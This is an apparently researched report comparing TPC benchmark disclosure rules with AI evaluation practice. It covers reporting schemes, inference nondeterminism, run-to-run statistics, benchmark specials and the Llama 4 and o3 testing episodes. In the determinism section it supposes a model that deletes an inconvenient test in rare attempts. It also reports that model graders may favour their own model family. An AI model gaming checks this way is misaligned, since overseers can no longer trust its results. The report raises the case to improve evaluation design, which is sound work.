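*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a 27-question questionnaire for people who create benchmarks. The questions cover who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. One important item is the judge, which might be a human expert, a test program or another model. A completed factsheet resembles a TPC specification more than a TPC disclosure report, because it explains how the test works for everyone who uses it rather than recording details such as the token budget a particular company gave its model.

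EvalCards, the format that Dhar and colleagues tried on their three models, is a short summary of one model. It lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages, the score on each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, the safety results and any outside risk assessments. Listing the languages can reveal gaps in testing. Qwen's developers announced that they had trained the model on 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues could trace evaluations in only 63. They also want every report to include a procedure for challenging its claims, with a named team and a deadline for replies. But the preliminary card has no field for the agent harness, the temperature or the token budget, so it would leave out the settings that change agents' scores the most.

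Each file in the Every Eval Ever format describes a single run and must identify the source of the result, the evaluation software, the model, the benchmark, the metric and the score. Temperature, token limits and other generation settings are optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. The TPC, by contrast, accepts no result without a full report, so it gets far fewer results, but each is much more useful to readers.

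Every Eval Ever files can also link to the model's answer to each question, with a checksum for the file. These answers can reveal errors that don't show in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite, and compared the answers one by one. On one reasoning test, the official records for the open model Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored a little above zero. On another test, the two sets of results weren't comparable because the order of the data had changed, which led the software to select different examples.

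Official guidance is less specific about format. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), which is voluntary and appears to still be an initial public draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to new research on how reliable AI agents are.

The International Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agents and safeguard tests from its scope. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol from METR, for how to design the agent harness and set up its computing environment. Evaluators therefore have to combine guidance from several documents for the evaluations whose scores depend most on the configuration.

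Canada's guidance comes from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose and method of every evaluation, the model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The settings include the model version, the temperature and the prompts. If a model grades the outputs, evaluators should also disclose its version and prompt and how far people checked its grades.

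ISED recommends including a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly might not be better. Checking whether intervals overlap is only a rough test. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question can detect a smaller difference, but readers need the individual answers to do this.

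### TPC items and their AI counterparts

The table matches the TPC's disclosure items with their nearest equivalents in an AI evaluation. The percentages come from Reuel and colleagues and Batzner and colleagues, so they describe what the database contains. The figures for model reports come from Reed and colleagues. "Optional" means that a file without the item is still valid.

| TPC item | AI counterpart | Schemes that include it | How often it is reported |
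|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and partners | Evaluator and its ties to the developer | Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards, ISED | Source information is compulsory in Every Eval Ever |
| Product version | Model snapshot | STREAM, Every Eval Ever, ISED | All records name the model, but not always the snapshot |
| Servers, memory and network | Provider that served the model; memory and processors for agents | Every Eval Ever (optional); International Network (provider) | Provider known for about 1% of results |
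| Benchmark kit and checksums | Evaluation harness and version | Every Eval Ever | Compulsory, but the version can be "unknown" |
| Settings changed from the default | Sampling settings, prompts and other elicitation | STREAM, Evaluation Cards, ISED, Every Eval Ever (optional), EvalCards (prompting only) | Temperature 6.1%, token maximum 4.4%; full elicitation in none of three model reports |
| Location of each software component | Agent harness, its tools and its limits | Evaluation Cards, Every Eval Ever (optional) | Plan and limits in 0% of agent results |
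| Number of records ingested | Number of tasks and how the evaluator chose them | STREAM, Every Eval Ever (number only, optional) | Number in 30% of records, weighting formats equally |
| Scores of both runs | Number of runs and uncertainty | STREAM, ISED (uncertainty), Every Eval Ever (optional) | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test in one of three model reports |
| Differences between the measured and priced systems | Differences between the tested and released models | STREAM | No count |
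| Total price | Cost of the evaluation or of each task | Every Eval Ever (optional) | No count |
| Run report and supporting files | Answers to each question and records of what the agent did | Every Eval Ever (optional) | No count |

Evaluators nearly always identify the model and usually identify the test, but they disclose less about how they ran the model, which is what most of the TPC's requirements cover. Every TPCx-IoT result also includes a price, while STREAM has no criterion for cost and EvalCards only mentions it as a possible addition. Batzner and colleagues include costs for some agent benchmarks. They used them to compare two agents built on GPT-5.4 and found that one was cheaper and faster than the other, though both had the same accuracy.

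No scheme in the table covers everything the TPC requires. An evaluator could cover most of the rows by answering STREAM's questions about elicitation and completing an Every Eval Ever file, including all the optional fields. Software could produce much of that file, since Every Eval Ever already has converters for the logs of three harnesses.

### Items the TPC doesn't need

The grader model has no counterpart in the TPC's rules, because calculating a TPCx-IoT score takes no judgement. When a model grades free-text answers, its judgement affects the score. If one grader accepts 70 answers out of 100 and a stricter one accepts 62, the same model scores eight points lower with the stricter grader.

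The grader may also be biased. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from their own model family and score them higher. A company that grades its new model with its previous one could therefore unintentionally favour it over competitors' models. If a report names the grader, readers can suspect this bias, but only a comparison with human graders can show how large it is.

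The audit by Reuel and colleagues doesn't include the grader among its minimal fields, so a result can pass its reproducibility check even if the grading model is unknown. The converter for Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, does save the grader's name and prompt if the log contains them.

AI evaluations also need a human baseline more often than TPC benchmarks do. A power company can interpret a result of 17 million readings per second by counting its own sensors, but a score of 44% on virology questions means little without knowing how virologists score. Reports need to disclose how the experts were tested, because they may have had less time, different tools or, as with Gemini, a harder version of the test.

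Safeguards are another item specific to AI. A chatbot may refuse a question about a pathogen, and its score then depends on its refusals as well as its ability to answer.

Finally, the buyer, not the sponsor, decides whether a TPC result is good enough. In a safety evaluation, the company that publishes the score also uses it to decide whether and how to release the model, so readers need to know what score would have changed that decision. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark. But neither company's report explained which combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

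## Repeat runs and determinism

Software is deterministic if identical inputs and settings always give identical output. If the bank asks its database for Alice's balance, there is one right answer, and a database that gives another is broken. But the time the database takes to answer changes from run to run, because it depends on what is already in memory, where the data sits on the disks and what else the servers are doing. This variation undermines the argument that the TPC's rules work because databases are deterministic, and that they can't work for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time.

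TPC scores measure speed, which varies between runs, so the TPC has always had to deal with varying results. TTA reported 16.97 million and 17.23 million readings per second for its two TPCx-IoT runs, a difference of about 1.5%, on the same servers with the same settings. AI evaluations have a harder problem because their answers vary too, although this is also true of some streaming systems.

### The two-run and two-percent rules

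The TPC (2025) requires two runs for TPCx-IoT, each with a warm-up followed by a measured part. The only activity allowed between the warm-up and the measured part is database cleanup by the kit's scripts. No activity is allowed between the two runs, not even a restart. A run still counts if the system recovers from an error by itself, but not if an engineer has to step in. The sponsor advertises the lower of the two scores and reports the other as the "repeatability run".

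Taking the lower score slightly penalises unstable systems. If the variation between runs follows a bell curve, the lower of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the system's true average. But two runs are too few to show how much a system varies, and the specification doesn't limit how far apart the two scores may be. It also doesn't stop a sponsor from repeating the whole test and publishing the best pair. The lower score in the best of ten pairs would typically be about 0.65 standard deviations above the true average, which more than offsets the penalty.

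The two-percent rules cover changes to the product after the test. The TPC requires revalidation after a cumulative drop of more than 2% and forbids supplier updates that worsen the published figures by more than 2%. Such a threshold is useful only if chance differences between runs are usually smaller than 2%. In TTA's test, the difference between runs was only slightly smaller.

### Streaming systems that give different answers

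A stream processor's output can depend on when events arrive. Suppose a bank's fraud check counts Alice's payments in ten-minute windows and raises an alarm when a window reaches eleven payments. If the check uses processing time, the time at which a payment reaches the stream processor, a payment made at 11:59 that arrives at 12:01 is counted in the next window. The check counts only ten payments in the earlier window and raises no alarm. On a rerun with a faster network, the payment arrives before 12:00, so the check counts eleven and raises the alarm. If the check uses event time, the time stamped on the payment, the network doesn't affect the result as long as the processor waits long enough for late payments.

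Tahir, Mayer and colleagues (2024) used event time throughout *How Reliable Are Streams?* because they consider processing-time results neither deterministic nor reproducible. Their tool, PGVal, checks whether stream processors meet their processing guarantees. An at-least-once guarantee means the system processes every event but may count some twice, while exactly-once means every event affects the result once.

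A correct total doesn't prove that the system kept its guarantee. If the system skips one of Alice's payments and counts another twice, the total is still eleven. PGVal's test programs therefore attach to each count the identifiers of the events it includes. A simple reference program, which Tahir and colleagues call the oracle, works out which identifiers should be there. The oracle runs as a single process, so it has no parallel workers that could fall out of sync.

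In tests, Kafka Streams, Storm and Flink each lost events in some configurations. Kafka Streams processed all events correctly when one program produced a single stream, but not when Kafka Streams had to join two streams. Even with a single stream, doubling the number of producers halved the share of events it processed reliably. Flink handled joins correctly with one producer but not with several. Storm became less reliable as the data rate rose. It processed 98% of events reliably at 16,000 events per second. At 66,000, it processed 86% reliably for a single stream and 70% for two, and at 92,000 these shares fell to 19% and 0.1%, respectively.

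Most of these failures happened because events arrived out of order and the system discarded the ones that had missed their window. The systems' developers could fairly reply that discarding late events is normal behaviour and doesn't break a guarantee about failures. Waiting longer would presumably have saved some of the events but increased latency. Tahir and colleagues couldn't use Storm's feature for handling late events separately because it had a bug that crashed the system. Flink, however, failed in a way that is harder to excuse. When the researchers crashed one of its processes, it restarted the job and then counted some events twice, despite its exactly-once setting.

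Wrong answers can also make a system look faster than it is. Karimov and colleagues count the events a system takes in. By that measure, Storm's throughput at 92,000 events per second would have looked high, although Storm was discarding most of the events. Tahir and colleagues count only distinct events that contribute to an output. They also measured how much a fault increases latency. After a process crash, the maximum increase was 2 to 4 seconds for Kafka Streams, 65 to 81 seconds for Flink and about seven minutes for Storm.

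Shared hardware adds more variation. On rented cloud servers, other customers' work can slow the network or the disks, so the same test may run faster on Sunday than on Monday. Tahir and colleagues gave each instance of a stream processor its own machine, ran every experiment at least three times and reported the averages. In *ESPBench*, Hesse, Matthies and colleagues (2021) gave each virtual machine its own physical server. They also ran every test three times, which they judged enough because the latencies varied little.

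ESPBench is a benchmark based on a factory whose machines send sensor readings. Its first query computes the average, minimum, maximum and number of power readings in each second. After a run, a validator computes the answers from the same input and compares them with the system's output. Hesse and colleagues wrote the query with a tool that lets the same program run on several stream processors, and ran it on Flink, Spark and Hazelcast Jet. Spark's answers were wrong, and they suspect that Spark, which handles events in small batches, put some batches in the wrong one-second window. They left Spark's latency for that query out of the results. Without the validator, they would have published that latency, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

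So a benchmark can be used on systems whose answers vary, provided there is a way to check them. AI benchmarks usually have one, such as an answer key, a set of test programs or a grader. Hesse and colleagues disqualified Spark's result because it was wrong, whereas an AI evaluator counts the wrong answers and publishes the share of answers that were right.

### Why a model's answers vary

Output varies between runs partly by design, because at any temperature above zero the software draws each token at random. An evaluator who runs the model can make these draws repeatable by recording and reusing the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The output still varies at temperature zero, even though the software makes no random draws.

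*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the best-known explanation. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and a model computes an enormous number of such sums to get the probabilities for a single token.

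The order changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, and the software adapts its calculations to the size of the group. Many people had assumed the cause was that a graphics processor does thousands of calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this is mostly wrong. When it repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, the results were identical down to the last bit.

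Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with the sum of four numbers. With only one request, the software splits the sum between two parts of the processor to keep both busy, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each part has enough to do, so the software adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The server would always give the same results for the same set of requests, but users can't see or control what other people are sending at that moment, so the variation looks random to them.

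Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This was one prompt and one model, so 80 shouldn't be taken as a typical figure, but the test shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

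In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences spread. They ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again with the requests arriving at six per second. In the runs they plot, the two outputs for a request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost at once, because the model generates each token from the ones before it.

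Runs that produce different text can still get the same score. A grader would probably accept either version of Feynman's birthplace. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and colleagues that found a 70% gap, in the most extreme case, between the best and worst outcomes across supposedly deterministic runs. Agents have more opportunities to diverge than models that answer a single question, and slow servers and time limits add to the variation.

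### What deterministic inference costs

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines that do the sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

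The two best-known open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's version and explained that outputs can vary because of batching and also because the server reuses stored calculations when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%.

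On a shared service, one request for a deterministic answer slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests together and got 845 tokens per second in total. An eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer instead, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to 415. A provider that offered determinism to one customer would therefore have to slow down other customers or set aside separate machines. Gond and colleagues think the work of building and maintaining such routines may be why people use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. Most evaluators of frontier models are customers of shared services, so they can't turn on deterministic inference themselves.

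Newer methods add less overhead. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, first generates tokens the fast way, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of the sums. If it finds a difference, it goes back to the last matching token. It checks only the requests that need determinism, and more than half of those need no correction. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt on its own, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. It produces 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It is wasteful when only a few requests are running, but an evaluator with thousands of tasks can keep the places full.

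Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun's determinism on only 32 prompts per model, with answers of at most eight tokens, though they also give a mathematical argument that it holds in general. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, show why a short test isn't enough. They define a system as deterministic if the same prompt, with the same model, configuration and initial state of the random sampler, always gives exactly the same logits, the raw scores that the software turns into token probabilities. They varied the batch, how the server split long prompts, the stage at which it processed each token, and its reuse of stored calculations.

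With Llama 3.1 8B, one version of vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the same version passed only 209. Every deterministic setup of vLLM and SGLang that Qin and colleagues tried with Gemma failed some comparisons of each kind. A mismatch in the last digit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these failures don't mean that three quarters of the answers would differ. But readers would learn less than they might think from seeing "deterministic mode: on" in a disclosure report. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and comes with a computer-checked proof. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

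Even with a perfect deterministic mode, an outsider would still need a full record of the configuration, because CoRun's guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of splitting the model across processors. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can be wrong, if it makes the same mistake every time. Nor does determinism make an evaluation more precise, because it fixes one outcome out of the many that could have happened. If the agent was lucky, everyone who repeats the test gets the same lucky result.

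This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model deletes an inconvenient test in one attempt out of 200 on a task. A deterministic evaluation would repeat the same attempt and most likely never show the problem. With 500 independent random attempts, the evaluator would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. A safety evaluator who has a deterministic mode should therefore use many seeds and record them, so that others can replay any attempt that went wrong.

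### How MLPerf Training handles chance

The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long computer systems take to train an AI model to a fixed level of quality. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it, and companies submit results much as they do to the TPC. Training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the data, so one run may reach the target sooner than another on identical hardware.

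According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the company trains the model a set number of times, discards the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the rest. If five runs take 20, 21, 21, 22 and 30 minutes, the result is 21.3 minutes, while a plain average would be 22.8. The results still vary, and MLCommons very roughly estimates the variation at plus or minus 2.5% for image benchmarks and 5% for the others.

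The required number of runs differs between benchmarks. Dell Technologies, which submits results, says it depends on how much the times vary, what each run costs and how likely a run is to reach the target. In Dell's list for version 3.0, an older round, the minimum was 40 runs for a medical imaging model, 10 for speech recognition and 3 for a large language model. If a company does three runs and drops the fastest and the slowest, the result is the middle one. AMD's instructions for reproducing its results from version 5.1, a more recent round, include ten runs for adapting the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

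Averaging doesn't help if a company's runs are all suspiciously quick. MLPerf therefore also uses reference convergence points, which show how much training the official version of the program needs to reach the target. A checking program compares each submission with them. If a submission gets there in fewer passes through the data than the official version with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to remove the benefit of a lucky start. Suppose the official version needs ten passes and a company's run needs eight, taking 24 minutes. That is three minutes per pass, so the adjusted time for ten passes is 30 minutes.

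AI evaluators could borrow this idea by running an open model, whose weights anyone can keep unchanged, through the same harness as the model being tested, and publishing its score beside its expected score. If the open model scored well below its usual range, readers would know that something was wrong with the setup before they drew conclusions about the model being tested.

MLPerf's own two-percent rule, as given in a 2024 copy of the MLCommons rules, lets reviewers excuse errors in a submission if correcting them would change performance by less than 2% in total and wouldn't affect the competitive order. This is sensible for a benchmark whose results vary randomly by 2.5% to 5%, because nobody could reliably detect the effect of such an error.

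### The precision of a 70% score

It is easy to work out how a two-percent rule would fare with an AI score. Suppose an agent attempts 500 independent tasks once each and solves 350, or 70%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.05 percentage points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about four points either way. Two percent of the score is 1.4 points. For a 95% margin that small, the evaluator would need

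1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.014² ≈ 4,100 tasks,

more than eight times as many. Few agent benchmarks come anywhere near that size, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench certainly don't.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. If the 500 tasks come from 100 software projects, five from each, an agent that handles one project well may solve all five of its tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks from the same project, the variance triples and the standard error rises to about 3.5 points.

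Running the same tasks again is much easier than writing new ones, but it reduces only part of the error. A score can be off because the agent was lucky in that run, or because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it. Repetition averages out the luck but doesn't remove the error from the choice of tasks. How much it helps depends on the agent. The table compares two agents with an expected score of 70%. One is the coding agent from the repeatability example, which has a 90% chance of success on half of all tasks of this kind and a 50% chance on the rest. The other always solves the same 70% of such tasks and never solves the others.

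| Runs of the same 500 tasks | 95% margin, unpredictable agent | 95% margin, predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| 5 | ±2.4 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±4.0 points |
| Unlimited | ±1.8 points | ±4.0 points |

Repeating runs wastes money with the predictable agent. The first few repeats help a lot with the unpredictable one, but no number of repeats alone brings the margin down to 1.4 points. Reaching that margin with five runs per task would take about 1,450 tasks, or 7,250 attempts. Running 4,100 different tasks once each would give the same precision with far fewer attempts, but someone would have to write those tasks first.

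These margins are for people who want to know how well the agent does on this kind of task in general. Someone who only wants to know whether an update has made the agent worse on these particular 500 tasks can ignore the choice of tasks, because the tasks are the same before and after. Even then, the TPC's threshold would be too tight for single runs. Two runs of the unpredictable agent typically differ by 2.6 points by chance. If an evaluator ran it once before and once after an update that changed nothing, the second score would still be more than 1.4 points lower nearly three times in ten. If the evaluator instead compared the average of ten runs before with the average of ten runs after, that false alarm would happen less than 5% of the time. The differences that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between single runs suggest that this example isn't exaggerated.

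AI evaluations could easily copy the TPC's practice of reporting the lower of two runs, which would lower the unpredictable agent's score by about one point on average. But the average and spread of several runs would be more useful to readers, and reporting them is closer to MLPerf's approach.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and they can often find out with fewer tasks. Suppose one model solves 350 of the 500 tasks and another solves 365, a lead of three percentage points. Readers who have only the two totals must treat the scores as independent, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points on the difference, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

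A paired comparison looks at the two models' results task by task. It counts only the tasks where they disagree, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which is better. Suppose the second model solves 30 tasks that the first fails, and the first solves 15 that the second fails. The lead is still three points, but the margin of error shrinks to 2.6, so chance is no longer a likely explanation. If the models instead disagreed on 165 tasks, 90 one way and 75 the other, the lead would be the same but the margin would be about five points. Pairing helps when the two models succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks.

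Two runs of the unpredictable agent in the table would give different outcomes on about 170 of the 500 tasks. If an evaluator compared two such agents with one run each, pairing would reduce the margin only from 5.7 points to 5.1. With ten runs each, the margin would be 3.0 points without pairing and 1.6 with it, assuming that both agents have the same chance of success on each task. An evaluator who wants to detect small differences needs both methods, because repetition averages out the random variation between runs, while pairing cancels the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

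## Whether the tested system is the one people use

A precise score is of little use to a buyer who can't get the system that was tested. The TPC therefore requires everything in that system, apart from the benchmark's own software, to be a commercially available product. It also bans "benchmark specials", which are features, products or prices that exist mainly to improve the score and have no matching use in real work.

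### Commercial availability and the ban on specials

The TPC specification for TPCx-IoT requires the tested products to suit the market that the benchmark models, and a significant number of users in that market must plausibly want them. The availability date of the complete system is one of three primary metrics, alongside speed and price-performance. A sponsor must give this date whenever it cites the result in public. Without these rules, a server maker could set a record with a prototype built from hand-picked chips and never sell it.

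A sponsor may publish a result before the product goes on sale. The TPC pricing rules limited the gap to six months until 2006, when the limit became 185 days.

Requiring software to be commercially available doesn't rule out specials, because a vendor can hide one inside a product that anyone can buy. Shanley (1998) writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that the TPC had always had this requirement, but realised in 1993 that a vendor could hide a component in an obscure part of its code and use it only for TPC tests.

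Legitimate improvements are hard to distinguish from benchmark specials. The top score on TPC-A, an early benchmark that simulated bank tellers, rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second. Shanley concedes that real systems didn't speed up that much. Some of the increase came from better hardware and software, and some from vendors fixing faults that the benchmark had exposed, which is what a benchmark is for. But the first results were poorly optimised, and vendors also learned from each other how to score well on the benchmark.

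The current specification lists seven questions for judging a suspected special. The TPC decides on a clear preponderance of the evidence as a whole, not proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a feature can be judged a special without failing every question.

### Oracle's discrete transactions

The ban grew out of a dispute over "discrete transactions", an option in the Oracle7 database. A database normally saves the old values of the data it changes so that it can undo unfinished transactions and give long-running queries a consistent view of the data. Oracle7 skipped much of this work in a discrete transaction by holding back all the changes until the transaction was complete. The Oracle documentation that Sargent (1993) quotes recommends the option for transactions that change only a few blocks of data, change each block once, and don't change data that long-running queries are likely to need.

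In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the option solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had also published audited results that used it. Oracle replied that it had followed the TPC's rules and that the option suited customers who specialised in transaction processing. Oracle also accused Standish of defamation and trade libel. Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem, a computer maker that was also calling for a review of the TPC's policies, was backing Standish financially.

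The TPC never formally decided whether discrete transactions were a special. The table applies its current questions to the evidence.

| Question | Evidence on discrete transactions |
|---|---|
| Is the feature generally available, documented and supported? | It was part of a product on sale. Standish called it poorly documented, but Oracle's documentation did describe it. |
| Do restrictions limit its use beyond the benchmark? | Yes. Besides the conditions above, programmers could use only part of the query language SQL. |
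| Is it poorly integrated into the product? | Critics said it interfered with Oracle's usual way of handling simultaneous transactions. |
| Does it exploit the benchmark's limited nature? | Standish said the option kept just enough data protection to run TPC-A. |
| Does the vendor discourage its use or fail to promote it? | Oracle defended it in public as a feature for high-volume customers. |
| Does it take uncommon skill to use? | Programmers had to check that each transaction met the conditions. |
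| Do real customers use it, or will they? | Standish thought that very few could, if any. |

On this evidence, the option looks like a benchmark special, mainly because of its restrictions and close fit to TPC-A. But most of the evidence comes from Oracle's critics, some of them competitors. A former DEC engineer recalls in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) that DEC pushed hard for the ban because it couldn't think of any real application for the option. DEC's own database also had features inspired by TPC benchmarks, some fairly narrow, but the engineer says DEC added them only if some class of real applications could use them.

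People at DEC also saw that a ban would be hard to enforce. In a message that Shaw (1993) quotes, DEC's Hal Berenson asked how a vendor could prove that a feature wasn't a special, and whether it would have to produce one customer who used the feature, or two, or ten. Another newsgroup post from July 1993 calls specials "in the eye of the beholder" and mentions that the only challenge to the Oracle results had failed. That failure is weak evidence about how hard a ban would be to enforce, since the rules at the time didn't mention specials.

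The TPC passed the ban in September 1993, and it took effect in June 1994, when the TPC (1994) issued a new revision of TPC-A. According to Shanley, Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October. The last question in the table, about how many sites use the feature, is the closest the TPC has come to answering Berenson, but the TPC sets no minimum number of sites.

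### Llama 4 and private testing

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and publicised a high Arena rating for the model. Testers soon noticed that the model on Arena was a different, "experimental" variant tuned for conversation. The released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

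Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of variants and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the variant correctly. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder (2025) reported that Arena also published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes.

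The variant's unavailability would have been enough to disqualify it under the TPC's rules. It is less clear whether it was also a benchmark special. Many people want a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to, so tuning a model for conversation has a real use, and Meta could have released the variant as a product. The bigger problem was that readers took the variant's rating as evidence about a different model.

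*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested as many as 27 private model variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies could withdraw private variants without publishing their scores. The TPC's rules have a similar gap, since they don't require sponsors to report how many configurations they tried.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Arena ratings often have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of 27 such ratings would on average be about 20 points too high, enough to make a model that is evenly matched with its opponent appear likely to win 53% of the time.

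Arena disputes that the effect matters much. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also objects to a plot in the paper that shows gains of over 100 points, because the plot came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of the scores.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But the variants also differ in ways that matter to voters, and new votes can't correct for that, because the chosen variant does win more often. Arena considers this good, since it helps companies find their best models. That is true only to the extent that the model that wins the most votes is also the best for other work. Willison was disappointed with Arena's reply and thought it skipped an important point in the paper.

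Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues had entered private variants to measure the effect of selection, so Cohere's total may include models entered for the study.

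LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already limited the leaderboard to publicly available models, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the listed version was the one the public could use. Arena's April 2026 policy is much closer to the TPC's rule. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

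The two-week limit is far stricter than the TPC's 185 days, but 30 days of access is much shorter than the three years of maintenance included in a TPC price. Arena also hasn't adopted the proposal by Singh and colleagues to publish every private score and cap the number of variants (for example, three at a time). Companies can still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't like.

### The two versions of o3

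The tested system can also differ from the one people use when nobody has deliberately customised an entry. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

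OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model used less computing power at every setting and was tuned for chat and other product uses. It also wasn't trained on any ARC-AGI data, whereas the preview was trained on part of the public training set. The benchmark provides that set for training, so using it wasn't cheating. But nobody could buy the preview, and its 87.5% score was not a result for the o3 released four months later.

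A TPC-style deadline of 185 days wouldn't have helped, because o3 came out 117 days after the first score. Arena's written confirmation is the more useful rule for AI because it addresses whether the released product is the one that was tested. ARC Prize acted as a good evaluator should by retesting the released model and publishing both results under different names.

*ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's current testing policy, has an unusual safeguard against benchmark specials. To qualify for the main leaderboard, a commercial model service must earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that a company with that many paying customers has to make its model good at more than one benchmark. The rule roughly resembles the TPC's question about how many sites use a feature. However, it excludes small companies, and it is based on the service's revenue rather than on the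 particular model. OpenAI would easily have met the requirement in December 2024, when it offered the o3 preview for testing.

### Checkpoints and safeguards in safety tests

Safety evaluators often test a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Their tests can take weeks, and the company may keep training the model in the meantime. For its *o1 System Card* (December 2024), OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on a "near-final checkpoint" of o1, and most of its tests for disallowed content on the version it released. It said the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

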